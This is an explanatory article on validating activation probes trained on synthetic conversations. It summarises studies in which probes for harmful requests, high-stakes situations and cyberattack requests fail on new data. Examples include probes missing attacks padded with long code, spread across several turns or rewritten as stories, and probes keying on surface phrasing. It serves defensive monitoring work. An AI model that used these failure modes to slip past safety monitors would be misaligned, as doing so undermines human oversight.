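A shop that wants to study how its assistant represents anger could have two models each write both angry and calm versions of the same complaints. Some calm customers should use angry words ("My brother was furious about his kettle, but mine is fine") and some angry ones should avoid them ("This is the third time I've explained this"). The shop should run the surface audit and the word classifier before it trains a probe, and rewrite the conversations if either does much better than chance. The angry and calm versions of a complaint should go in the same set, either training or test.

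The shop can then compare the probe with the baseline conversation by conversation. Suppose that, out of 400 test conversations, the probe alone classifies 60 correctly and the baseline alone classifies 20 correctly. The probe leads by ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points if the conversations are independent. The shop should repeat the comparison, training on one model's conversations and testing on the other's. If the lead disappears, the probe has probably learned how one model writes angry customers.

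## Testing whether probes trained on synthetic conversations work on real ones

An anger probe can clearly beat a text-only baseline and detect something real in a model's activations, yet still fail on a shop's real customers if their conversations differ from the training data in topic, length or format, or if far fewer of them are angry. A probe that only detects words like "unacceptable" may do well on real complaints, because angry people do use such words. A good score on real conversations may therefore be enough for a shop that wants to find angry customers, but not for a researcher who wants to know how the model represents anger.

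Probes can perform much worse on data from a new source. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, with over 98% accuracy on held-out requests from the same sources. One of these probes, on Llama 3.1 70B, recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a benchmark it hadn't seen. Part of that drop could be due to the classification threshold. If the probe's scores were lower on all the new text, it could miss nearly every harmful request and still rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

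Another of their tests is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content in requests but kept the phrasing, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63–92% of the harmless versions as malicious, which suggests they relied heavily on phrasing.

### From GPT-4o's messages to human ones

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trains probes to flag conversations in which a mistake by the assistant could do serious harm. GPT-4o invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and wrote messages for each in four languages and a range of tones, lengths and styles. It then rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded the unclear ones. They also used a word classifier to remove messages that depended heavily on telltale words such as "crisis" or "minor". About 8,000 messages remained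 for training.

The probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets. Five of the six are human-written: people's chats with an assistant (where a model wrote the replies), medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The sixth, ToolACE, is synthetic. This is good evidence that a probe trained on synthetic messages can rank human ones fairly well.

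The test was still easier than real use because the researchers again discarded ambiguous cases and balanced the two classes. GPT-4o labelled the outside datasets too. In a manual check, its labels agreed with people's 87% of the time, while people agreed with each other 78% of the time, so the labels are reasonable. But they cover only cases that GPT-4o rated as clear. Even on these, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations when the researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of low-stakes ones.

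The probe also still responded to some word cues after the change of data. It labeled a question about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but labeled it as low-stakes when the researchers deleted "emergency".

The size of the change in vocabulary doesn't reliably predict how well a probe will do. The probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on chats with an assistant, which had a KL divergence from the training data of 1.77. Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers were closer to the training data, with a KL divergence of 0.82, but the probe's AUROC on them was lower, at 0.90. People agreed with each other on only 58% of the labels for these prompts, so a less clear concept may have mattered more than unfamiliar words.

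Adding 32 labelled real conversations from the test sources improved the probe, and the synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. A builder who can label a few hundred real conversations should therefore probably train on some and test on the rest.

### Which synthetic examples a probe needs

More synthetic data doesn't help much if it leaves out whole kinds of conversation. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm somebody, and replies that follow the user's instruction, then tested them on 6,462 conversations from 14 outside datasets. Four language models wrote the training conversations from prompts that described each kind of conversation in the test datasets.

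Three of the four high-stakes datasets are human-written, but many of the others contain constructed replies, such as a standard refusal or a model's rewrite of somebody's text. Checkervarty calls examples from all these sources "real", but "collected" is a safer word.

| AUROC | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Followed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 synthetic examples, tested on outside datasets | 0.91–0.93 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.60–0.80 |
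| 590 synthetic examples, tested on outside datasets | 0.93–0.95 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.71–0.93 |
| Trained on one synthetic kind, tested on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained on one collected kind, tested on the others | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The ranges in the first two rows cover the four writing models. The last two rows are medians.

A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation learned most of what it needed to detect the other kinds. Training on one kind of failure to follow instructions helped much less with the others, because an assistant can fail in different ways, such as refusing, repeating an earlier answer or contradicting a document. For each concept, only about 7 to 11 synthetic examples of any single kind produced half of the possible improvement.

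Probes appeared to generalize better across kinds of conversation with synthetic data than with collected data. The gap was 0.11 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies and 0.21 for instructions. The smaller collected training set may explain some of the gap for instructions, but size probably doesn't explain the gap for high-stakes situations, where the collected sets were larger. Success on a new kind of synthetic conversation is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on a new kind of real one.

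Checkervarty offers a rough way to budget for this. If a concept covers $K$ kinds of conversation and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of $T$ on the others, a mixed training set needs about

$$1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a single kind would. With five kinds and a $T$ of 0.8, that is 2.6 times as many. On collected data the estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 datasets, and on synthetic data for 8 of 13.

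Synthetic text was sometimes the harder test. With 590 examples, the high-stakes probes averaged 0.96–0.98 on the three human-written datasets and 0.82 on ToolACE, the synthetic one. The stakes in ToolACE often depend on context that barely appears in the text. For example, a request for a share price is routine unless a trading firm is about to act on the answer.

### Longer prompts and different endings

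Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini show how a probe can fail even when the activations contain the relevant information. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short. Security experts curated the attack examples, and the harmless examples included real user traffic.

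The long test prompts were partly artificial. The researchers took short requests and surrounded them with computer code, which brought the harmless prompts to an average of over 900,000 tokens. Most of the probes had never seen a long prompt in training:

| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
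| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |

The probes differ mainly in how they combine evidence from individual tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a plain average, so the surrounding code has far more influence on the result. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It caught 97% of the long attacks without training on any long examples, which means that the activations already contained the information needed to detect them. However, taking the highest value can produce more false alarms on longer prompts, because they contain more values that might be high by chance. The version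 that used single tokens flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts.

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Other changes remained difficult, and the selected probe missed 26% of synthetic attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories.

How a conversation ends can matter as much as its length. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes on true and false statements and tested them on conversations built from templates. The probes worked fairly well when the conversation ended with a lie, but very poorly when small talk followed the lie. Ending every conversation with the same request for the model to check for lies greatly improved the results. Even an irrelevant request to count letters helped somewhat, perhaps because it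 gave every conversation the same ending.

These results depend on the builder already having a batch of conversations in the new format, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted each format's average activations before testing. A monitor can't do that for the first conversation it processes.

The method also works on harmful requests, though the gains are smaller. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested it on 13 published benchmarks, training on 12 and testing on the one left out each time. Asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" did about as well. The averages hide some bad results, though. For example, asking the model to read the message carefully barely changed Llama's average but lowered its score on one benchmark from 83 to 63.

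### Starting with only a few real positives

Someone building a probe may have thousands of ordinary conversations but only a few that show the behaviour the probe should detect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this problem by training probes on one to ten real spam emails and either an equal number of normal emails or 1,750. Among the five best probes, using all 1,750 normal emails raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by nine percentage points.

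The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write more spam based on the few real messages. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse. The software rejected exact copies, but some of the new messages were still very similar, and many variations on a few emails contain little more information than the originals.

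The probes may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o mini's writing, since the model had written 90% of the spam once the spam set grew tenfold, and none of the normal emails. Anyone who adds synthetic positives to real negatives should have the same model write some negatives too, and should remove near-duplicates by comparing meaning as well as wording.

The spam tests used human-written emails and text messages, not conversations with an assistant. When the researchers switched the probes from emails to texts, the extra normal emails raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught by three points. A separate test of honesty used a model's own replies. All the test sets were balanced, and the researchers removed emails that the model had misclassified. The word "reliable" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for a monitor that has to find rare cases in ordinary traffic.

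### When one conversation in 1,000 is positive

Suppose a shop trains a probe to find customers who threaten its staff. On balanced synthetic data, the probe catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, so about 99% of the conversations it flags contain a threat. But among real customers, only one conversation in 1,000 contains a threat.

In 100,000 real conversations, the probe flags 95 of the 100 with threats and 999 of the 99,900 without. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that really contain a threat, is 95 out of 1,094, or about 9%. In general, with a sensitivity of $s$, a false-positive rate of $f$ and a share $\pi$ of positive conversations,

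$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}.$$

The probe distinguishes threats from harmless messages as well as before, so its AUROC is unchanged. AUROC alone is therefore little evidence of whether a monitor is usable. For half of the flagged conversations to contain threats, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,000 harmless conversations, even if the probe flagged none of them. One of the human-written datasets in the high-stakes study had only 43 low-stakes conversations, too few to measure even a 1% rate.

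To account for attacks being rare, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, this would treat one missed attack as being as bad as about 100 false alarms. At that base rate, about 12% of the short prompts flagged by their selected probe would be attacks.

A precision of 9% is too low for blocking customers automatically, but it may be fine for deciding which conversations the shop's staff should read. They would read 1,094 conversations instead of 100,000.

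### From synthetic tests to real traffic

The shop should start with the easiest test, which is to vary the model that writes the conversations. It could have four models write threatening and harmless messages, train the probe on three models' conversations and test it on the fourth's, then repeat this with each of the other models left out. The lowest score matters as much as the average. The choice of writer can make a large difference. In Checkervarty's study, probes for followed instructions scored from 0.71 to 0.93 depending on which model wrote their training data. Llama was the best writer for high-stakes situations and the worst for harmful replies, so a model's results on one concept don't reliably predict its results on another.

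The fourth model should also get new prompts, because the old ones may lead it to reproduce the same cues. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, merged two of its 18 datasets before holding any out for testing, because both used the same background instructions. Even with new prompts, a good result is weak evidence that the probe will work on real conversations, since language models share many stereotypes. If the probe does badly, the shop can skip the later tests.

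Next, the shop should change the format without changing the labels. It could put the threat in the first message and follow it with ten calm ones, paste a long order history into the conversation, or end with a routine question about delivery. It should also leave out one kind of threat at a time. If the probe fails only on long conversations, changing how it combines tokens may fix the problem without new data.

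The third test uses human-written text. The shop could recruit people to play difficult customers and add any real threats it has on record. Two people should label each conversation without seeing the probe's score, and the shop should keep the cases where they disagree. It should also write some harmless messages that use the vocabulary of threats, such as "this delay is killing me". If the probe fails, the shop can train it on some of these conversations, but will then need new ones for the next test.

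The final test uses unfiltered traffic and human labels. Precision is fairly easy to measure. If staff read 200 of the flagged conversations and find threats in 9% of them, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Missed threats are much harder to count. If staff read 3,000 of the unflagged conversations and find no threats, the true rate could still be 0.1%. Among nearly 99,000 unflagged conversations, that would be about 99 missed threats, so the probe's sensitivity could be as low as 49%. The shop can reduce this uncertainty by reading more of the unflagged conversations that scored closest to the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. It can also check how many of the threats that staff reported independently were also flagged by the probe.
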